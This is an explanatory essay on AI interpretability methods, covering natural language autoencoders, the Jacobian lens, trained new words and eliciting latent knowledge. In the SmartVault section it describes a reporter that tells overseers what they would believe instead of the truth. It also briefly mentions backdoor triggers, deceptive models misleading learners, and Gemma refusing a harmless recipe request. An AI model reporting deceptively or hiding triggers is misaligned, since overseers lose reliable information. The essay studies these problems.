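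Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal link between the words and the output, but argue that the training score measures something else. A description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how Texas comes into the answer. If the reconstructor needed only to recover Texas, both descriptions would score the same. A description could even give a false account of what the activation does without lowering the score, as long as the reconstructor could still recover the activation from it. In the terms used for the multiplying machine, the score does not test for explanatory faithfulness, whereas editing an activation and observing the output does.

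Auditors have still found NLAs useful for suggesting hypotheses. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA explanations helped them trace unprompted replies in Russian to faulty training data.

### False details in the explanations

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about what they explain. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' statements about passages against the text. Statements about the general theme were true more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring words were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting true statements increased the rebuilding error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual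 false statements. Checking against the text can't test statements about the model's own processing, such as a claim that it was planning a rhyme.

Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and trained three more using the same method. For the released NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the statements in the explanations. Even so, a separate language model that saw only the explanation picked out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave a man's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave three wrong names.

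Lek and colleagues found that unsupported statements became more common as rebuilding improved in the three NLAs they trained, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The two teams studied different models and used different judges. The percentages may also overstate confabulation, because a model can infer something its text doesn't state, and a description of that inference would count as unsupported even though it was true of the activation.

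Training does little to remove false details because they hardly affect the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between two activations as an angle. The reconstructor typically missed the true activation by 22 degrees. Changing one token (a word or part of a word) in the explanation moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Similarly, a person 22 metres from a target who steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 metres away. A fluent false account therefore increased the error by only 0.06 degrees, while an explanation of an entirely different activation increased it by almost 24.

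Dingeto reversed specific claims one at a time in a released NLA's explanations, and could show that the rebuilt activation depended on only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, since the test also missed some information that the activation was known to contain. Simple classifiers that Dingeto fitted directly to the activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist of the text. The verbalizer may therefore be filling in details that the activation barely records. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims through changes such as reading several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. Their assessment is not independent, since Mossing had worked on the original method.

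### Words a model is disposed to say

Another method from Anthropic translates an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, with no second network to invent details. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much a small change in each number of one list changes each number of another. For every layer, they calculated how small changes to the activation would affect the model's final activation, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

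J = average of (∂ final activation / ∂ activation at this layer)

The model already has a fixed table, W, that turns a final activation into a score for each token. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens applies it to the adjusted activation:

token scores = W(Jh)

Gurnee and colleagues average across contexts because they want to know what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, even if it isn't about to output it. Suppose pushing an activation in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9 in one context, by 0.6 in another and not at all in a third. The average is 0.5, so this direction counts towards "spider" in every context, including the third. The lens in effect supplies a concept vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, without the need to collect examples.

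Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's readings for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else in it unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 54% of the time for the smallest of three Claude models and 70% for the two larger ones. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 rose to the top of the lens's list before the answer, 49.

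Some tasks don't depend on these representations even when they are present. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens readings. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on classifying texts as positive or negative. With the directions removed, the model also did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out its working. The directions therefore seem to carry intermediate results that the model needs for a flexible task and hasn't written down, which is the part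 of its processing that most resembles deliberate reasoning.

These representations make up a small part of the activation, but they had most of the effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 lens directions at a time, the number usually active together. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation beyond what random directions did. The researchers then took an independently derived vector for each unstated intermediate concept and split it into the part that lens directions could express and the rest. Swapping the first part, which usually held 10% to 15% of the vector's variation, changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering through the lens directions.

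The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to score longer phrases. The lens also does not show how concepts relate, so a list with "dog", "man" and "bite" would not show who bit whom. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these reflect noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise.

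### What the untranslated part might contain

An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in activations unexplained, and the Jacobian lens leaves at least 90%. Neither figure is the share of the model's concepts left unexplained, because variation is measured by squared distance. Activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on what the model writes, and they vary little along the lens directions, which strongly affect its reasoning.

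Most of what the lens leaves out probably involves concepts people already have. For ordinary concepts, about 93% of the variation in the concept's own vector lay outside the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sparse autoencoder features furthest from those directions mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. In one test, a model continuing a passage with fixed-width lines broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared, and replacing it with another changed the answer. The model had been using line length, a familiar concept, even when the lens didn't show it. NLAs provide further evidence, because English descriptions can recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The experiments used different models and layers, so this range isn't strictly comparable with the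 7% that lay within the lens directions, but the gap is large.

The NLA's own remainder is harder to interpret, but much of it could have ordinary causes. The verbalizer outputs fewer than 500 tokens, and the text it describes is often longer than that. An activation may record details of the exact wording that don't fit in the explanation, and some of the variation may be noise that later layers don't use. The verbalizer may also leave out information it could have included. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, simple classifiers could read certain facts from the activations with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the explanations stated those facts correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a different kind of reader, which first reconstructs the source text from an activation and then answers questions about it. It recovered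 up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

The reconstructor may also account for some of the unexplained share, which fell from more than 60% after the warm start to between 20% and 40% after further training, while the model under study stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the FVE kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the unexplained share depends partly on when they stopped training.

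A description can tell a reader something true about an activation without raising the FVE, even if the reconstructor is perfect. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, also of length 1, and its smallest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the directions still possible. That average is zero both for left and right and for all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the description, and the FVE doesn't change. Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and having it remove the noise, since "horizontal" then helps it choose between candidates. On three models, this limited the growth in unsupported statements and kept most of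 the gain in useful information.

The part of an activation that an NLA does explain could also involve concepts that no person has. The verbalizer might describe such a concept with a cluster of familiar words that happened to let the reconstructor reconstruct the activation. The size of the remainder therefore can't prove whether the model used only human concepts.

### Telling the possibilities apart

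Each possible source of the NLA's remainder predicts a different result if researchers change one thing at a time.

| Possible source | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replace activations with their rebuilt versions | The model's output hardly changes |
| Detail cut for length | Allow explanations two or four times as long | The remainder shrinks |
| Weak verbalizer | Fit new classifiers for particular facts | They find facts that the explanations omit |
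| Weak reconstructor | Train a larger, separate one on the same explanations | The remainder shrinks although the text is the same |
| Concepts people lack | Improve all of the above | Part of the remainder persists and affects the output |

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break with the "mouse" version, Opus 4.6 still wrote "rabbit", perhaps because it could get the rhyme from other positions or layers. Researchers would have to replace activations in many places at once before concluding that the missing part is noise and does nothing.

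Dingeto's work comes closest to this set of tests. It uses new classifiers to tell whether the activation lacks a fact or the verbalizer left it out, and a separate reconstructor to expose private codes. But someone has to choose what each classifier looks for, so the classifiers can show only that some of the remainder is ordinary.

To look for unfamiliar concepts, researchers could run a sparse autoencoder on the remainder and keep the directions that affect the output on new texts. They could then show people passages where a direction is strongly active, paired with very similar passages where it is not, and test whether people can sort new passages. If people succeed, the concept is learnable, and many of the concepts found this way would probably already have names. If people fail after long practice, the direction may represent a concept that people cannot learn, though researchers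 could still study it by its effects, as Pierucci and colleagues propose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it misbehave, may be unable to report the trigger even though researchers can detect it by other means. This would limit what the model can put into words, but the trigger could still be an ordinary phrase that anyone who found it would understand.

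## New words for what a model has learned

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary English, and the Jacobian lens can list only tokens already in the model's vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words will not be enough. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect this to hold even for concepts that seem shared, such as good code. They therefore want new words for both human and machine concepts.

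They think words suit this purpose because the words people keep using have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it tells a listener almost nothing. Words like "doomscroll" fall between these. Similarly, a network's full list of weights is too detailed to explain much, and a benchmark score is not detailed enough. Words also combine, so anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

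A new word may also discourage researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine". This would remind researchers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment, but they would still have to find out how.

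### Four objections

One objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and that machines that outperform people will widen the gap. But outperforming people need not widen it, because a program can win by searching further with familiar ideas. Much of what grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was familiar ideas in unusual combinations.

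Another objection is that existing words are enough, since a long enough description could express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but answer that such descriptions are too cumbersome to use or combine. This concedes a lot, because a concept that can be described in existing words is composable. This part of their argument is therefore about the length of descriptions and does not require any concept to be impossible to express in existing words.

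Other critics want a complete map of a model's circuits. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not meaningfully understand it. Others want an exact account with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody would study machine intelligence atom by atom, so everyone already accepts some abstraction.

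### Training one word

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token to the table and train only its embedding.

1. Start the new embedding from random numbers or a copy of an existing word's embedding.
2. Put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. Pair each request with one response that shows the concept and one that does not.
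4. Adjust the new embedding so that the model becomes more likely to give the first response than the second.

Every other weight stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

They first tried this on answer length, using Gemma, an open model from Google. They asked for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, and replaced "ensure" in the request with a new token. None of Gemma's answers to the test questions had the right length when the request was in plain English, but many did when it included the new token.

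A second word stood for variety. The test was to guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random has this chance of finding it within n guesses:

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, close to the 22% that two numbers out of nine would give. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance.

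The new words for length and variety taught the model human concepts. A third word instead gave people a name for something the model had learned, its own standard for a good answer. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, or "extremely not" good, Gemma later rated them at 3.8 and 3.2 on average. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives almost everything 4 out of 5. But the word worked with "not", which the training had never included. When the researchers asked for an extremely not-good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest.

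### Asking the model what its word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts on a small version of Gemma. Each word had 2,100 training examples, and they tested it on 100 new questions. They measured how far it moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the behaviour in the examples:

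gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score in the examples − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 15.8 would close 27.1 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 65%.

They then asked Gemma what the new words meant. It could often describe them, although it had not been trained on descriptions of them. It had learned one of the words from wrong answers, and it described answers of that kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

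A fluent description could still be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with each description and measured the effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation. To get the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions with the new word and nearly the same questions without it. A stronger model, Gemini, then summarised the answers as a single instruction. They also asked for one-word synonyms. The table shows how much of the gap the longer descriptions and the synonyms each closed.

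| Concept | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

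The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words, but the test measures only one property of the answers. The description for wrong answers included instructions to be unhelpful, reply with a random word or a string of characters, and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, more than the word itself. Gibberish counts as wrong, so this score does not show that the description captures what the word means to the model.

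It is also unclear how much of each description came from Gemma's account of its word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that when Gemini summarised the answers about the "like" word, it may have noticed how often "like" appeared in them. Such a summary may still be useful, but it is an observer's report rather than a self-description. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same work, says that nobody has yet established when models can describe their words, and asks whether they would do so less often for concepts that depend less on particular vocabulary.

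### Synonyms for machines

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" as one of its synonyms, which looked like a mistake. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened answers from a version of Gemini, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they seem odd or unrelated to people but have the same effect on the model. Another is "unrivaled", which produces flattery when used to request an answer, closing 25% of the gap.

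Gemma may partly have been giving synonyms for the word each embedding started as. The researchers started the embedding for flattery from a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "unmatched" and "unique". They also started the word for frequent use of "like" from "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact" and "precise". The influence of the starting word would also explain why the synonyms for the "like" word hardly worked.

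"Lack" is harder to explain in this way, especially because it affected two models. But Hewitt and colleagues report no test of how people would interpret it. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that the answer should leave things out.

### Control without the concept

A person who can use a word to control a model may still not have the concept. Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, one each for short answers, answers with more numbers, and "likely" answers. An answer counted as likely if Gemini gave it a noticeably higher probability than an ordinary answer to the same question. Gemma produced a likely answer 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. When it was asked for all three concepts at once, the combined scores were 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

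Of the concepts tested, that of a likely answer is one of the closest to a machine concept, since a model's probabilities define it. A user can type the new word for it and get likely answers without being able to tell them from other answers or say what the word leads the model to change. For her the word is a placeholder, like the number words a toddler can recite before knowing what they mean. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

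The word can still help her learn the concept. She can ask the same question with and without it, put "not" or "extremely" before it, and compare the answers to guess what it changes. A test of whether she has learned the concept would show her new pairs of answers and ask which one the model gave in response to the word. The published experiments measure what models do with the words and don't include this test on people.

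Even if she passed, she would understand a pattern in the model's answers, but not how the model produces them. Training finds an embedding that brings out the pattern, whether or not the model relied on any such concept before. The new words are therefore better for naming concepts than for giving the faithful explanations that premise 3 is about.

### Teaching the interpreter

Ayonrinde treats interpretability as communication in both directions and proposes two ways to teach the interpreter new concepts drawn from a model's own representations. In Pre-Explanation Learning, the interpreter learns the concepts before getting the explanation, much like the pathologists who practised on patches of tumour beside fat. In Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, the interpreter learns them during the explanation.

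A conversation could adapt this teaching to the learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that a language model should track what its user knows and finds confusing, offer help without being asked, and build her understanding over many turns. The paper borrows an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but not slower positional play. It could then choose puzzles to suit her and answer her questions about a new concept called "super_chess_37".

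The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it notes that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules. A deceptive model could also mislead the learner, so the paper recommends other methods where safety is at stake. It suggests questioning a model while altering its activations to see whether its explanations match the changes, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

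Testing such a teacher is expensive, because every learner steers the conversation differently. The paper suggests using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. But "lack" affected Gemini much as it affected Gemma, so a stand-in might quickly learn a word that would puzzle a person. The final test would have to use people. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of ultra-strong machine learning, under which a system must teach people what it has learned well enough to measurably improve their performance.

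### Concepts that models fail to pass on

Describing a concept can teach it only if words can express it. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can pass concepts to each other. One model, the transmitter, labelled a set of texts yes or no by following an instruction, such as to decide whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model, the receiver, saw only the labelled texts and wrote an instruction that would have produced the same labels. The researchers then applied both instructions to new texts and compared the results.

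They measure the match in bits of mutual information, which is how much one set of labels reveals about the other. Suppose the original instruction divides 100 new texts evenly between yes and no. If the reconstructed one agrees on all of them, the match is 1 bit, and if it agrees on 50, no better than chance, the match is 0. If it agrees on 80, with the mistakes divided evenly, the match is

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

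Real matches can be much weaker. In a check on 55 concepts, recovery was 0.052 bits, which corresponds to about 63% agreement when the labels are evenly split.

A concept might fail to get through only because the instruction was badly worded, so Spangher and colleagues first searched for the best wording. They collected short pieces of instruction that improved results, combined them, and estimated how many useful pieces they had missed. Ecologists estimate unseen species in the same way. If a search finds S different pieces, of which f₁ turned up once and f₂ twice, the estimated total is

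S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

With 40 pieces, 10 of them seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimated total is 40 + 90/10 = 49, so about nine are missing. The researchers then extrapolated how much the missing pieces would add.

They did this for 1,270 concepts from eight fields, including humour, peer review and news homepages, using 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion weights. For each concept, they plotted transmission against the models' general ability and fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve that levels off. They set the threshold for success at the level the three best models reached when transmitting simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

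| Group | Concepts | What happens as models improve | Typical kind of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | 321 | Levels off at or above the threshold | Local patterns, such as a joke's setup and punchline |
| Rising | 884 | Still improving among the best models tested | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Bounded | 65 | Levels off below the threshold | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

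The last description fits only some of the bounded concepts. Identity and social groups made up 23% of them, and other things outside the text made up another 15%.

The rising group depends most on extrapolation, because a line that still slopes upwards may flatten later. Spangher and colleagues tested their curves by hiding the most capable model and predicting its result. Their method of choosing between the two shapes had a typical error of 0.062, compared with 0.051 when they used an S-shaped curve for every concept. More of the rising concepts may therefore level off than the table suggests, though not necessarily below the threshold. Some concepts are also hard to place in a group, since 163 of the 1,270 had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same one when the researchers resampled the data.

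They had more direct evidence about the bounded concepts. All 65 stayed below the threshold with GPT-5.6, a model far more capable than the other 14. Showing the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help either. Adding examples to the transmitter's instruction made little difference. Of 449 concepts tested this way, about 40 improved noticeably for each of two transmitters, but only four improved for both, about as many as expected by chance.

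These limits concern what models can put into an instruction, but a learner may gain more than she can write down. A baker who can feel when dough is ready might be unable to explain how she tells, and would then fail as a receiver. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver's written rule could lose what the examples conveyed, though a version of the test that let the receiver include examples in its instruction did no better. A match can also occur without either model applying the intended concept. For example, if the transmitter marks longer texts as "yes", the receiver can recover that rule perfectly.

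No people took part in the transmission, so the results do not directly show what people could learn from a model. All 1,270 concepts came with English names and descriptions, so the bounded concepts are human ones that models fail to convey to each other. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65. People agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of these (76%). For example, trained annotators agreed on who a dark joke was aimed at with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.72. The kappa was only 0.19 for the originality of a joke's premise.

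People also agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 rising and reaching concepts for which there were studies, including how funny a joke is. So the concepts that are hard for models to transmit are often not the ones people disagree about. The comparison is rough, because people in those studies applied a concept rather than working out a rule from someone else's labels. Two people can agree that a television scene is a parody without being able to write instructions that would let a stranger recognise one.

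## The diamond in the vault and translation between ontologies

People don't need to learn a model's concepts if they only want the answer to a question they can already ask in their own terms. The owner of a diamond may not care how her security system represents the world, as long as she can use it to find out whether the diamond is still there. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, argued that even getting this answer is hard. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report information that it has but that its ordinary output doesn't show.

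### Two ways to answer the owner

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so a trained system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

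Some sequences lead to a good video but a bad result, such as when a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predictor can get the video right only if its calculations somehow account for the screen, so its activations probably contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second output, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions. People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the right answers, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

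To see what the reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are sets of variables with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. The person's variables include the diamond's location, and the predictor's variables may be quite different. One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out the values of the person's variables from the predictor's. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

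The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A hand taping up a photograph | No | No |
| A thief slips a perfect screen in front of the lens and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

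People can label the first three situations correctly, and both reporters get all three right, so training on these examples favors neither reporter. Adding the fourth would penalize the translator for its true answer, because the labelers see only the actions and the video and would answer "yes".

Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who planned a break-in can label it correctly even if it would fool other people. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. This reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt the camera's memory. AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor might learn such facts through training much more efficiently than people could by doing science.

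They also considered penalising complicated reporters during training, which could favour the translator because a human simulator has to contain a model of a whole person. This works if the predictor is fairly simple. But if the predictor describes the room in terms of particles and fields, a translator needs a long series of definitions to get from these to a diamond, and simulating a person may be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video, which would make its answers vary without making them true.

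These counterexamples don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can think of a plausible way it could fail.

### When nothing in the model matches "diamond"

An ontology is the set of objects and properties that a person or a model uses to represent the world. In one of the report's easier examples, the person's variable for the diamond has values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every position in space that records what is there. The translator can search the positions until it finds the diamond, then check which of the person's values covers that position. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond. A chemist could write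 most of that rule, though it might be long.

The hardest case is a predictor whose variables are neither parts of familiar objects nor groups of them. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches of this kind, and think the net that predicts best may have no variables like the familiar ones. Someone who learned to use such a net could predict videos with it, but might not know how to use it to tell whether they showed a real diamond. She then couldn't supply the right answers for training a reporter. Christiano and colleagues hope that people who found the correct translation would recognise it, just as they can see when a puzzle is solved. They wanted a procedure for explaining how people would recognise it for any net, but did not have one.

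Sometimes there may be no correct translation. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for another with the same size and cut. If the owner inherited the original from her grandmother, her diamond is gone. But a predictor that tracks only the kind of material at each location will predict the same video either way, and need not record which stone is on the pedestal. No calculation on its variables can then determine whether her diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they ask only for clear answers that can be worked out from information the predictor already has.

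A solution to ELK need not be a faithful explanation of the kind premise 3 is about. The owner can understand that her diamond is gone even if she doesn't know how the thief took it or how the predictor inferred that it was gone. A solution could exist even if the predictor used concepts that no human could learn, as long as the values of its variables determined the values of the owner's.

### How much ontologies might overlap

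Davidson's argument against wholly untranslatable languages leaves open how much two ontologies overlap. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a conjecture about this by Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because they would form clearer concepts like those people use. Beyond human ability, they would become harder to interpret as they replaced these concepts with better ones that people lack. If he is right, methods that find human concepts in today's models may not work as well on much stronger models.

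AlphaZero, which surpassed human ability in chess during training, offers a small test of Olah's conjecture. The rise and fall that McGrath and colleagues found for Stockfish's measure of threats fits the conjecture. But this is one measure out of many, and AlphaZero may have learned a more accurate version of the human concept of a threat than Stockfish's formula captures.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is more optimistic. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, and a short summary captures the ones that do. Many kinds of mind would then find the same summaries useful and adopt them as concepts. For example, nobody can track every molecule in a room, but anyone who wants to predict what the air will do needs something like the concept of temperature.

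In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that translation is possible under three assumptions. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a hidden variable, or latent, to explain a pair of observations.

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe.
2. Each agent's latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once an agent knows its value, one observation provides no further information about the other.
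3. Alice can work out the value of her latent from either observation alone.

If all three conditions hold, the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's, whatever latent he chose.

Suppose a factory fills each bag with marbles that are all red or all blue, and that vary in size at random. Alice and Bob each model two marbles from the same bag. Alice's latent is the bag's colour, which she can learn from either marble. Bob's latent might be which machine filled the bag. If the machine did not determine the colour, then even knowing the machine, Bob could learn from one marble that the other was red, which condition 2 rules out. So Bob's latent must determine the colour, which means that machines can be translated into colours.

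The guarantee fails if the bags are mixed. Suppose half the bags hold 90% red marbles and half hold 10%, and Alice's latent is the kind of bag. One marble no longer reveals the kind of bag for certain, so condition 3 fails. Bob could now choose the colour of the first marble as his latent. This satisfies condition 2, because once he knows that colour, seeing the first marble tells him nothing new about the second. But if he guesses the kind of bag from that colour, he will be wrong one time in ten. Wentworth and Lorell use the same choice of latent to prove that translation is guaranteed *only* if condition 3 holds.

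Their theorem also covers approximate cases. If a bag is equally likely to be either of two kinds, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. Seeing one marble leaves 0.47 bits on average, and seeing three leaves 0.14. Bob's latent can leave at most twice that much uncertainty about Alice's. With one marble per observation, the limit is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, but with three it is 0.28 bits, so Bob's latent must remove most of the uncertainty. Temperature works well for the same reason, since even a small portion of a gas contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature of the whole.

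If Alice is the diamond's owner and Bob is the predictor, the theorem gives her a way to work out the value of her concept from the predictor's variables. But the conditions are least likely to hold when she most needs a translation. A perfect fake breaks condition 3, because the camera can't show whether the diamond is real. Condition 1 fails whenever the predictor's predictions differ from hers, as they will if its model of physics is more complete than hers. Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

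### Do networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collected evidence that different networks represent the world increasingly alike as they improve. They suggest that pictures and text are both partial records of the same world, and that networks trained on either will therefore approach a shared statistical model of it. They named the hypothesis after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

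One of their tests compares a vision model with a language model, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they list the other pictures whose activations in the vision model are closest to its own. They do the same for its caption in the language model, and the score is the share of items the two lists have in common. Scores were higher for more capable language models but reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches on average in lists of ten. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated lists of ten from about a thousand pictures would share 0.1 items on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the scores reflect weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

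In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some other measures exaggerate the agreement between larger networks. Larger networks tend to have more numbers in each activation, and some measures score long lists of numbers as similar even when the lists are unrelated. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and so more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs.

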